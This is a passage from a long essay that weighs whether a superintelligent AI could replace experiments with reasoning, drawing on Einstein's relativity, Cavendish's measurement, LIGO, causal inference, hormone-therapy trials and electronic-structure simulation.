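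A more ambitious defence of Yudkowsky is that Solomonoff induction compares whole programs, each of which has to account for everything in the frame. The shortest program that produces an apple may be one that starts with simple laws, runs a universe until apples grow in it, and then points to the right place. Apples require chemistry, and chemistry requires quantum mechanics, so the apple's existence might be evidence about deep physics even though its fall isn't. Yudkowsky has something like this in mind when he imagines using infinite computing power to simulate every universe with simple physics.

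Nobody knows whether that program would be shorter than one that draws a red object and moves it downwards. It would need bits, possibly a great many, to specify one camera on one planet at one moment. No physical machine has infinite computing power, so the argument describes a theoretical upper limit rather than something that someone could build. The pictures of the apple and the grass in titotal's analysis are also computer graphics, and titotal says the software behind them included neither theory of gravity, so any reader who saw relativity in the bend of the grass was mistaken.

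Light might be a better clue than motion, since relativity grew out of the study of light and a photograph records light. But an ordinary webcam stores only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and so loses most of the detail in the spectrum that a physicist would want.

titotal accepts that a real superintelligence would be far less constrained than the machine in the example and that, given the same experimental results, it could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did. It would still need those results. But it would start with a few centuries of them, so what they contain matters more than what it could learn from an apple.

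### What Einstein had to work with

Both sides can use Einstein as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk, call him impressive for finding relativity with so little data. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, agrees that data were scarce. Newton's theory of gravity was not in crisis at the time, and its one known failure was that Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than the theory predicts.

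The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit is about 43 arcseconds a century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. titotal gives 38, which was the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. Simon Newcomb revised it to 43 in 1882, which matches the prediction of relativity. Le Verrier used records of the times when Mercury crossed the face of the Sun, going back to 1697. Relativity adds only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, but the effect builds up over the some 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century, while an apple's fall is too short for it to build up.

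Astronomers blamed the discrepancy on an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because in 1846 Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus in the same way, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he told them to look. Mercury's discrepancy turned out to come from an error in Newton's law instead, but it would have been hard to tell that just by thinking about the orbits. Zahavy suggests that an AI that seeks compact descriptions of data might also have patched Newton's theory with Vulcan. A perfect reasoner would have kept both explanations open and asked astronomers to look for the planet.

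Once relativity existed, though, the old records were strong evidence for it. Suppose that Vulcan, whose mass and orbit nobody knew, could equally well have produced any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100, so that the observed 43 had a probability of 1 in 100. Relativity predicts 43 with nothing to adjust, so the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in its favour. The ratio is the same whether the observation came before or after the theory.

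Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that old data count. They describe the rule of counting only new observations as a crutch for a civilisation with hindsight bias and scientists who cheat. I think the rule deserves more credit, because even an honest theorist who knows the answer can keep adjusting a theory until it fits. Einstein had less room to do this than most. His draft theory of 1913 gave 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and that failure was one of his reasons for abandoning it.

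The history of that draft is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations in 1912 and 1913, but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. According to Zahavy, this mistake delayed the theory by two years. Better mathematics would have saved those two years without any new measurements, and Le Verrier had published his anomaly half a century earlier.

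Yudkowsky and Soares also say that eight years passed before relativity was tested on new data, and that the delay held up no real progress. The test took place on 29 May 1919, when British expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to see how far its gravity bent their light. But Einstein had presented the finished equations on 25 November 1915, only three and a half years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be counting from 1911, when he first predicted how much light would bend. His prediction then was about half the correct value of 1.75 arcseconds. A German expedition went to Crimea to test this during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned its leader. Good photographs would probably have shown that the prediction was wrong.

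The correction shows the value of both reasoning and observation. Einstein found the missing half of the deflection by reasoning, with Mercury's orbit as a check, before anyone had a usable eclipse photograph. But for four years he had held a prediction that was wrong by a factor of two, and one successful eclipse observation would have exposed the error.

He also inherited a lot more than the phrase "so little data" suggests. He began in 1907 with the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, so that a person in a closed box can't tell whether a planet is pulling them down or a rocket is pushing the floor up. titotal lists the same spaceship among the rival explanations for the apple. The ambiguity that makes it impossible to infer Newton's law from webcam footage was the clue Einstein used. But his idea holds only if everything falls at the same rate, which people had to confirm by measurement.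 By Zahavy's account, Newton's pendulums established it to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one in ten million, and Loránd Eötvös to one in a billion. Einstein also had James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which rest on decades of laboratory work.

Even a good experiment can fail to decide between two theories. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and looked for a difference in travel time. Physicists expected one because they thought that light and the Earth both moved through a substance called the ether. Michelson and Morley found no difference of the expected size. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity, published in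 1905, explained the result without an ether. Both theories predicted what Michelson and Morley saw, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1, and repeating the experiment more carefully would not have changed that. Physicists had to choose on other grounds, such as simplicity.

### AI models with old libraries

Researchers can test some of this by hiding later data from a machine. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that success would amount to artificial general intelligence. The AI would have much more to work with than three frames of an apple, including Mercury's orbit, Maxwell's equations and special relativity.

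The first attempts have mostly failed, according to Zhang (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on an article in *Nature*. An independent researcher trained a language model on text from before 1900, then described to it some puzzling results of the period and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. When asked how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually just imitated the style of old physics. Another team trained a model on text from before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because the dates on historical documents are unreliable and later material had slipped into the training text.

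A third experiment is more informative. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the data, but it produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. Because the simulations followed Newton's law, the right law was in the data and the model failed to infer it. This is evidence about this model and perhaps others like it, but not much evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably notice that one law fits all the systems.

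In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) observe that the most prominent AI systems in physics are now excellent predictors that learn from huge datasets, while the deepest theories have often begun where data were sparse or misunderstood. They think AI lacks the ability to ask the right questions and invent the right principles. Zahavy similarly argues that language models can't make the leap to new premises, although he thinks a current one could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. These arguments don't support the objection from experiment, although they are sometimes taken to. If the obstacle is a lack of imagination, a superintelligence would get past it without any new data.

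In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough, and the machine gets only the knowledge that existed before it. Passing would be remarkable, but a test like this can't show how often existing data are enough, because it leaves out the questions that nobody could have answered at the time. In 1911, one such question was what genes are made of, which took biologists decades of further experiments to answer.

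Nobody knows how many of today's open questions are like Mercury's orbit and how many are like the gene. Medicine has had at least one like Mercury's orbit. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed a connection between two sets of papers that didn't cite each other. In one set, researchers had found that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. In the other, researchers had found that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white in the cold, tend to have unusually thick blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment from reading alone. A controlled trial published three years later tested the idea and found that fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not those who had it because of another disease.

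## Can reasoning make up for measurement error, missing instruments and unknown causes?

Swanson could find the fish oil treatment in a library because other people had already measured the right things well enough. Often, though, the measurements are too rough, the necessary instrument doesn't exist yet, or the data show that two things vary together without showing which one causes the other. A better reasoner can help with all of these problems, but with some more than others.

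### Two apples and six billion videos

Random error is scatter in measurements that shrinks when someone averages many of them. If each measurement misses the true value by a typical amount σ, and the misses are independent of one another, the average of *n* measurements typically misses by

σ / √*n*,

which statisticians call the standard error. The average of a hundred measurements is ten times as accurate as a single one. So a large pile of bad data can sometimes do the work of a good instrument, and a machine that could watch every video on the internet would have a very large *n*.

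Two falling apples show how far this goes. Suppose they weigh 0.1 kg each and their centres are half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the pull between them as

*F* = *Gm*² / *r*² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by 0.1 kg gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, so in ten seconds each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres towards the other, roughly the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. titotal's figures for both are about ten times smaller, apparently because titotal didn't divide by 0.1. The same mistake leads titotal to estimate that the apples would take five days to collide in empty space, when they would take about 30 hours.

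Even with the correction, the webcam would need far too much video. If software can place an apple to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error in one clip is about 75,000 times the movement. Just reducing the standard error to the size of the movement would take 75,000², or about six billion, clips. At ten seconds each, that is nearly 1,800 years of video. An apple that falls for ten seconds also drops almost 500 metres. In a more realistic fall of half a second, the movement is 400 times smaller, and the number of clips needed rises to about a thousand trillion.

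These are only large numbers, and a defender of superintelligence may not mind large numbers. The draught is a worse problem. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the pull of the other apple. If the air pushes one way as often as the other, averaging slowly removes its effect. But if it tends to push the apples together, it produces a systematic error, a bias that all the measurements share and that averaging does not remove. With a bias *b*, the typical error of the average is

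√(σ²/*n* + *b*²),

which never falls below *b*, however large *n* becomes. titotal thinks such a bias is plausible here, because two apples side by side may alter the flow of air around them. If the air pushed them together with a billionth of the force of that gentle breeze, a perfect average of infinitely many clips would make gravity look about eight times too strong.

titotal calls it "literally impossible" to tell the two pulls apart. That is probably too strong. The pull of gravity depends on the masses of the apples and not on the air, so videos of heavy and light apples, some of them filmed on mountains where the air is thin, would contain a clue in principle. But this works only if the videos happen to vary the right things by enough.

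### Cavendish's shut room

Henry Cavendish measured the same kind of pull in the 1790s with lead, a wooden arm and a telescope. He hung the six-foot arm from a thin wire and put a two-inch lead ball at each end of the arm. He then placed a 350-pound lead weight beside each ball, so that both weights pulled the arm round in the same direction. The wire held the balls up against the Earth's much stronger pull but hardly resisted twisting, so the pull of the weights could still turn the arm.

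In *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* (1798), Cavendish reports that the pull on each ball was only about one fifty-millionth of its weight. With his first wire, this pull still moved the ends of the arm about 19 millimetres, a turn of about one degree. (titotal says the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree, which looks like a misreading of the force ratio.) The heavy lead made the force more than 50,000 times as strong as the pull between the apples, and the wire let that force move the arm far enough for him to see. He also swung the weights to the other side of the arm and took half the difference between the two positions, which cancelled any influence that stayed the same.

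Cavendish isolated the apparatus from other influences. His friend John Michell, who designed the original version, seems to have planned to move the weights by hand. But Cavendish thought that small differences in temperature would stir the air, so he closed the room, moved the weights from outside with a pulley and read the scale through a telescope.

The arm still crept for up to an hour after he moved the weights, which gravity would not cause. He suspected the wire, so he kept it twisted for two or three hours, but it sprang back normally. He suspected magnetism, so he turned the weights around and later replaced them with magnets, but neither test explained the creep. Then he thought the weights might be slightly warmer than the case around the arm. He doubted this mattered, but tested it by putting lamps under the weights. They warmed just enough to stop feeling cool to his fingers,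 and the arm moved 14 divisions on the scale instead of about three. When he cooled the weights with ice, the arm crept the other way.

Cavendish reasoned his way to a list of possible causes, and a mind with a modern theory of heat might have ranked warm air first. But Cavendish, a very careful experimenter, considered this cause, which was the real one, and thought it improbable until his test with the lamps changed his mind. He also worried that the air current might "act always, or commonly, in the same direction", which would make the error systematic. He responded that he had repeated the measurement in different weather and at different temperatures.

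He concluded that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water. The modern figure is 5.52, according to the American Physical Society's *June 1798* (2008), and nobody improved on his measurement for almost a century. But his result contains one mistake that nobody needed an experiment to find. He says that both of his wires gave an average of 5.48, whereas the six results for the first wire in his own table average 5.31. He seems to have read a 4.88 as 5.88. A machine that read the whole scientific literature would presumably find a great many slips like this. (Correcting it gives an overall average of 5.45, which is slightly further from the modern figure.)

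A modern version of the experiment shows the two kinds of error even more clearly. Westphal, Hepach and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of Gravitational Coupling between Millimeter-Sized Masses*, measured the pull between two gold balls, each with about a thousandth of the mass of an apple. They put the balls in a vacuum with a metal shield between them to block electric forces. The pull was so weak that a person standing 2.5 metres away, or a Vienna tram at 50 metres, would exert as much gravitational force on the ball. They got their best data between midnight and five in the morning, and ran the main series over Christmas. After 350 hours the random error was down to 1%, but their value for the strength of gravity was 9% below the accepted one. Known systematic errors were large enough to explain that gap. Ten times as much data would have cut the random error to about 0.3% without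 reducing the 9% gap.

Physicists still disagree about the exact strength of gravity. A dozen precision experiments in the past 50 years have produced a spread of values, as Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* recounts. Stephan Schlamminger, of the US measurement institute NIST, spent ten years repeating a French experiment to see whether he would get the same number. A colleague subtracted a secret amount from some of the weights so that Schlamminger couldn't steer the result towards the answer he expected. In 2022, just before he was due to learn that amount, he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. In April 2026 his team published a value 0.0235% below the French one, and the difference remains unexplained.

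A superintelligence might have thought of the air pressure years earlier. It might even find the cause of the remaining disagreement in the two laboratories' records. But if the cause is something neither laboratory recorded, someone will have to go back to the apparatus.

### Theories that waited for instruments

In 1916, Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in space that lengthen it in one direction while shortening it in another. Physicists first detected one directly on 14 September 2015, using the two detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States. Each detector compares the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. At its peak, the wave changed the difference between the arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton (calculated from the figures in Abbott and colleagues, 2016, *Observation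 of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*). To detect this change, LIGO's engineers had to hang 40-kilogram mirrors from chains of four pendulums and reduce the ground vibration reaching them by a factor of more than ten billion.

Physicists spent part of those 99 years arguing about whether the waves were physically real. The argument lasted until a conference in 1957, and better reasoning could have settled it sooner. But Joseph Weber was already trying to detect the waves in the 1960s, and a network of laser detectors searched from 2002 to 2011 without finding any. The improved LIGO was three to five times as sensitive in its best frequency range, so it could search very roughly 30 to 100 times as much space. It detected a wave two days into the data that Abbott and colleagues analysed.

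The LIGO Scientific and Virgo Collaborations (2016) explain in *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* that the signal was strong enough to see in the filtered data without any model of what a wave should look like. A perfect theorist would therefore have had little advantage in spotting it, and none before the detector existed.

Ordinary radio telescopes did provide good indirect evidence that gravitational waves exist. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor had found two dead stars orbiting each other, and by the early 1980s radio observations showed that the pair was losing energy as relativity predicted. These observations didn't reveal that pairs of black holes collide, which nobody had observed before 2015.

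Better thinking can also get more out of an existing instrument. The system that keeps LIGO's mirrors aligned also shakes them slightly, and conventional methods had stopped making progress on reducing the resulting noise. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained an AI controller in a simulation fitted to measurements of the Louisiana detector. On the real detector, the controller cut this noise more than thirtyfold at frequencies between 10 and 30 hertz.

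AI can also help design new instruments. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used about 1.5 million hours of processor time to search through layouts of lasers and mirrors. They found 50 that did better in simulation than an optimised version of LIGO's planned successor. One might observe the aftermath of colliding neutron stars almost 70 times as often. The researchers think most of the layouts would not require new kilometre-long tubes, so some could be upgrades to the present sites. But a layout has to be installed before it can detect anything, and Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, describe the design and location of the next generation as still under discussion.

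The search for the Higgs boson is a similar case. Theorists proposed the particle in 1964, but the theory did not predict its mass. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and started it up in 2008. Within days, a faulty connection between magnets put it out of action for more than a year. Physicists at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Before the discovery, physicists had combined failed searches with precise measurements of other particles to narrow the mass to roughly 120 to 170 times that of a proton, and it turned out to be 133. The inference was impressive, but it relied on measurements from earlier colliders.

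Kelly's claim that physicists without a collider would "know nothing new" still goes too far. Fast particles from space, called cosmic rays, constantly hit the atmosphere, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. In the 1930s, physicists discovered two new particles, the positron and the muon, by observing cosmic rays, which required a detector but no collider. But the Large Hadron Collider produces a Higgs boson only once in several billion collisions, and the most energetic cosmic rays are too rare and scattered for anyone to record billions of their collisions.

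### Which one is the cause?

Even perfect measurements can fail to show which of two things causes the other. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that 40 exercise and sleep well, 40 do neither, 10 only exercise and 10 only sleep well. Perhaps exercise improves sleep, so that 80% of those who exercise sleep well, against 20% of those who don't. Or perhaps good sleep gives people the energy to exercise, so that 80% of good sleepers exercise, against 20% of bad ones. Both explanations predict the same four numbers. Even a survey of a billion people would not help, because each person's answers would be equally likely under both explanations.

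A third possible explanation is that an easy job leaves people with both the time to exercise and the peace of mind to sleep. This is confounding, in which a hidden common cause makes two things vary together although neither causes the other.

An experimenter can find out which explanation is true by tossing a coin to decide who exercises. If exercise improves sleep, 80% of the exercisers and 20% of the others will sleep well. If either of the other explanations is true, 50% of each group will, because the coin, rather than the usual causes, now determines who exercises.

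Observation without experiment can sometimes show which way causation runs. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated in cars generally, but among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. This pattern shows that the two are causes of the breakdown, not effects of it. A reasoner who looked for such patterns among thousands of variables could find many causal links, but usually not all of them.

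How many experiments would the rest take? Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, give an exact answer for an idealised case. If each experiment can randomise only one of *N* variables, the worst case takes *N* − 1 experiments. If it can randomise any number of them at once, the worst case takes only

log₂(*N*) + 1,

rounded down where necessary. For 1,024 variables this means 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

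The researcher gives each variable a different ten-digit label of zeros and ones. The first experiment randomises every variable whose label has a 1 in the first place, the second randomises every variable with a 1 in the second place, and so on. Any two labels differ somewhere, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. If the other responds, the first is a cause of it. All ten experiments randomise the variable whose label is all ones, so the researcher never sees what normally affects it. In an eleventh experiment, the researcher therefore observes without intervening. None of the eleven has to wait for the result of another.

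This theorem shows that a superintelligence can replace a thousand experiments with eleven by planning them well. But without prior knowledge of the system, no reasoner, however intelligent, can manage with fewer than eleven in the worst case.

Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or random error, but living things are full of feedback, and medical data are full of hidden causes. Their method also requires randomising half the variables at once. For the roughly 20,000 human genes, the formula gives 15 experiments, but a cell with half its genes switched on or off at random would almost certainly die. If each experiment on 1,024 variables can randomise only 32 of them, the worst case rises from 11 experiments to 111.

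### Hormones and heart disease

Doctors learned how much this matters from hormone therapy, which women take to relieve the symptoms of menopause. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because the treatment also seemed to protect the heart. In 1998 a pooled analysis of observational studies estimated that women who took the usual combination of two hormones had about a third less risk of coronary heart disease, as *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned over 16,000 women to the hormones or a placebo, reported 29% more heart disease in the hormone group. The margin of error ran from 2% to 63% more, so the size of the harm was uncertain, but there was no sign of protection.

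An obvious explanation is confounding, since women who chose hormones may have been richer, healthier or more careful about their diet. A less obvious problem was that researchers had compared time on the treatment with time off it, as *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes. Suppose the hormones cause heart attacks mainly in the first year or two. Women who have one early may die or stop the treatment, so the women still taking it later are mostly those it didn't harm, and their good health makes the treatment look safe.

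Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, tested how much of the disagreement better analysis could remove. They reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested protection, as if it were a series of trials. In each one they compared women who were just starting the hormones with similar women who were not, and followed both groups from that moment, including women who later stopped. The protection nearly disappeared, as those who started had 42% more heart disease in the first two years and 4% less over the whole period. These results were similar to the trial's, and Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in the time since menopause and the length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement.

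This is one of the best examples of reasoning in place of an experiment. The data came from nurses whom no one had assigned to a treatment, and the new method didn't depend on knowing the trial's result. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* attributes many disagreements of this kind to avoidable design flaws. A superintelligence in 1998 might well have noticed the flaw and warned doctors four years before the trial's results did so.

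But it could not have been sure. The margin of error on the 42% ran from 8% less heart disease to more than twice as much. The method also assumes that the researchers have allowed for every important difference between the women who start and those who don't. The main reason to believe they did so for the nurses is that the result agrees with the trial, which came out six years before the reanalysis. Without a trial, a hidden cause could have skewed the result in either direction without anyone knowing.

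The trial did not settle everything. Hernán and colleagues found 16% less heart disease among women who started within ten years of menopause and 12% more among the others, though the margin of error for each group included the possibility of no effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers research up to 2019, includes 47 observational studies that still show about a fifth fewer heart attacks among users. It also reports that the women in the trials were older and had more illnesses. Part of the old disagreement may therefore come from studying different women, and even a well-run trial's average for one group can mislead doctors about another.

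### Experiments that nobody had to run

A good reasoner can sometimes find an experiment that has already happened by accident. In south London in the early 1850s, two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets. One drew from a sewage-filled part of the Thames, while the other had moved its intake upstream in 1852. When cholera came in 1854, the physician John Snow realised that the companies had in effect divided hundreds of thousands of people into two groups with little regard to wealth or neighbourhood. He counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses with the dirty water and 37 with the cleaner water. But Snow still had to gather data in person. Many residents didn't know which company supplied them, so he went from door to door and used a chemical test for salt to tell the two waters apart.

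Good reasoners can also work out how often their instruments will mislead them. The LIGO physicists needed to know how often noise alone would look like a gravitational wave, but they couldn't record pure noise because nothing can shield a detector from these waves. They shifted one detector's data in time by more than a wave takes to travel between the two detectors, so any match between the two sets of data had to be a coincidence. By repeating this with different shifts, they used 16 days of data to show that noise would produce a match as strong as the one they had detected less than once in 203,000 years.

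The method works only for noise that is independent at the two sites. A disturbance that affected both detectors at once would be a systematic error, and shifting the data would not expose it. To check for such disturbances, the physicists relied on seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors at each site, which showed that nothing in the surroundings could account for more than 6% of the signal.

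Accidental experiments have a similar limit, because they can only test things that already happen. Snow could compare two kinds of water because Londoners were drinking both, but a drug that hasn't been made yet has no users to study.

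## Can simulation replace experiment?

In principle, a computer could work out what a drug would do from its chemical formula, before anyone has made the drug. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry. He thought the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. A superintelligence that could solve them might calculate the results of experiments on molecules, materials and perhaps living cells without running the experiments.

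Dirac was right about the laws, at least for everyday matter. The argument could still fail for three reasons: the calculation may require too much computing power, tiny errors may grow until they ruin the answer, or nobody may know exactly what to put into the equations.

### The cost of an exact answer

The main equation is Schrödinger's. Its solution for a group of electrons, the quantum state, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. If a computer divides space into *K* points along each dimension, one electron has *K*³ possible positions and *N* electrons have

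*K*³ᴺ

possible arrangements. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points per dimension, their state has 10⁸⁴ terms, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Electrons are interchangeable, so most of these terms repeat one another. But even without the repeats (and ignoring a property called spin) about 10⁵⁴ remain, which is more than ten thousand times the number of atoms in the Earth.

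Nobody will ever write out the full state of a salt crystal on an ordinary computer, but chemists rarely want it. They want to know, for example, whether two molecules will react. There may be a way to calculate that without calculating the full state, just as a mechanic can measure the pressure in a tyre without locating each molecule of air.

The most widely used shortcut is density functional theory (DFT). It replaces the quantum state with the density of electrons at each point in space, which on the same coarse grid takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory is exact in principle. But nobody knows the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, and researchers have been looking for good approximations to it for over 60 years.

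There is probably no perfect shortcut for every system. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that an efficient way to calculate the exact functional in all cases would also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable even for quantum computers. But this result concerns the worst case, and the materials people want to build may be much easier.

titotal gives the example of the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. The simplest version of DFT often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW, which treats the effects of electrons on one another more carefully, is much more accurate but also much slower. The cost of DFT grows as *N*³ and the cost of GW as *N*⁴, where *N* counts only the outer electrons. titotal assumes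 that DFT takes one minute for 100 electrons on a computer with 128 processor cores, and ignores any other difference in speed between the methods:

| Outer electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Even GW wasn't accurate enough for titotal's goal of getting within 1% of the true band gap for any material. In the results titotal cites, a full GW calculation was off by 8% for diamond, one of the simplest crystals.

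A larger test had similar results. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared four versions of GW with measured band gaps. The most accurate version was off by an average of 0.31 electronvolts over 101 materials, a large error given that silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts. They tried that version on 171 materials, but 70 of the calculations failed, mostly because they ran out of memory or processor time. The project used several million processor hours.

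But some of the disagreement came from the experiments. For beryllium selenide, the calculated gap was 3.98 electronvolts, while the reference measurement was 5.5. Großmann and colleagues argue that the experimenters had measured a different, larger gap. A later experiment measured the smaller gap at 3.8 ± 0.2 electronvolts. A good calculation can therefore reveal that a measurement is misleading, although in this case confirming that took another experiment.

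### What machine learning has changed

titotal's timings, from 2023, are already badly out of date. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *mlGW*, note that better algorithms had stretched GW to tens of thousands of atoms on the largest supercomputers. They went further by training a neural network to predict the correction that GW makes to DFT, and using a second network in place of DFT itself. They applied this to a silicon cluster with 30,115 atoms and 109,768 outer electrons. It took about 20,000 core-hours, or less than a week on titotal's 128 cores. titotal's *N*⁴ rule would give about 280 million years.

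This is an enormous gain in speed, but not in accuracy. The network was trained on GW calculations for small crystals, and on its test crystals it agrees with GW to within 0.013 electronvolts on average. But in the comparison by Großmann and colleagues, a closely related version of GW differed from measurements by 0.60 electronvolts on average, more than forty times as much, and the network reproduces that error. It also handles only six elements so far, and Zhang and colleagues had to retrain it to model a defect in diamond. Its predictions for silicon clusters did match the measured band gaps well.

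There are also two ways to improve the accuracy. One is to learn from experiments. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (2026) describes a model that learns how far calculated band gaps tend to be from measured ones, and comes close to the accuracy of GW with a fraction of the computation. The other is to learn from better calculations, which is more interesting for the argument about superintelligence because the new training data don't have to come from a laboratory.

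Luise and colleagues did this with Skala, a neural network that supplies the missing functional in DFT. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all for small molecules, which they or others had calculated with methods that require too much computation for large ones. On a standard set of chemical problems, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against 3.2 for the best established method in their comparison, which takes several times as much computation to run. So computers can produce data on small systems and use them to make better predictions about larger ones.

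Chemists usually aim for an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, because small errors in energy greatly change the predicted speed of a reaction. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross changes the predicted speed about fivefold. Skala's average error on one standard set of barriers was 1.75 kilocalories per mole, enough to change the predicted speed by a factor of about 19. That is good enough to discard hopeless reactions, but not to set the running time of a chemical plant. Luise and colleagues also say that accurate training data are still hard to produce for systems with strongly correlated electrons, where no simple arrangement of the electrons is a good starting point.

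Researchers can simulate how atoms move without simulating electrons by using a machine-learned interatomic potential, a model that predicts the forces on atoms directly from their positions. According to *ILMlip* (2026), such models are nearly as accurate as the method they learned from, and the computation they need in principle grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Some also work outside the conditions they learned from. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learned from crystals near their resting positions and could then run stable simulations of liquids.

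They still think that most successes so far are sophisticated interpolation, and they give an example of how a good average can mislead. In one benchmark, the energy of the system was off by only 0.008 electronvolts, but the barrier to an atom's movement was off by about 0.74 electronvolts. At room temperature, an error that large would change the predicted rate of movement by a factor of roughly three trillion. Batteries depend on this movement, so an engineer who trusted the energies could be very wrong about the battery.

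Needing little computation per atom isn't enough for biology either. Simulations of this kind usually advance about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) at a time. A bacterium contains about 10¹¹ atoms, so simulating one second of its life would take about 10²⁶ position updates. A computer that made a million billion updates a second would need some 3,000 years to simulate that second, and nearly four million years to simulate one division, which takes a fast-growing bacterium about 20 minutes. So Kelly was right that a simulated cell can run faster than a real one only by leaving things out.

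Whether simulation can replace experiment depends on the system. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. But in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he argues that such systems always contain "pockets" of regularity where a shortcut exists, and that science consists largely of finding them. A bigger brain might use more of them.

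Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that this makes experiments necessary, since in most cases nobody can deduce in advance where the pockets are. He also cites Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent formal system of a certain kind can prove every truth of arithmetic, but this doesn't help his argument much, because laboratories don't prove theorems. And a computer can sometimes test a shortcut against a slower calculation, as it did with Skala. Duraisamy's argument is stronger where the slower calculation is itself impossible, as it is for a whole cell.

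### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two states that are almost identical soon lead to very different results. If errors double every *T* days, a forecast that starts with an error *e* stays useful until the error reaches some larger size *E*, which takes

*T* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. The logarithm makes better measurement a poor bargain. If errors double every two days, instruments that are a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about 20 days, since 1,000 is about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more.

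In weather forecasting, measuring small features such as thunderclouds more accurately extends the forecast by even less than the formula gives, because errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones.

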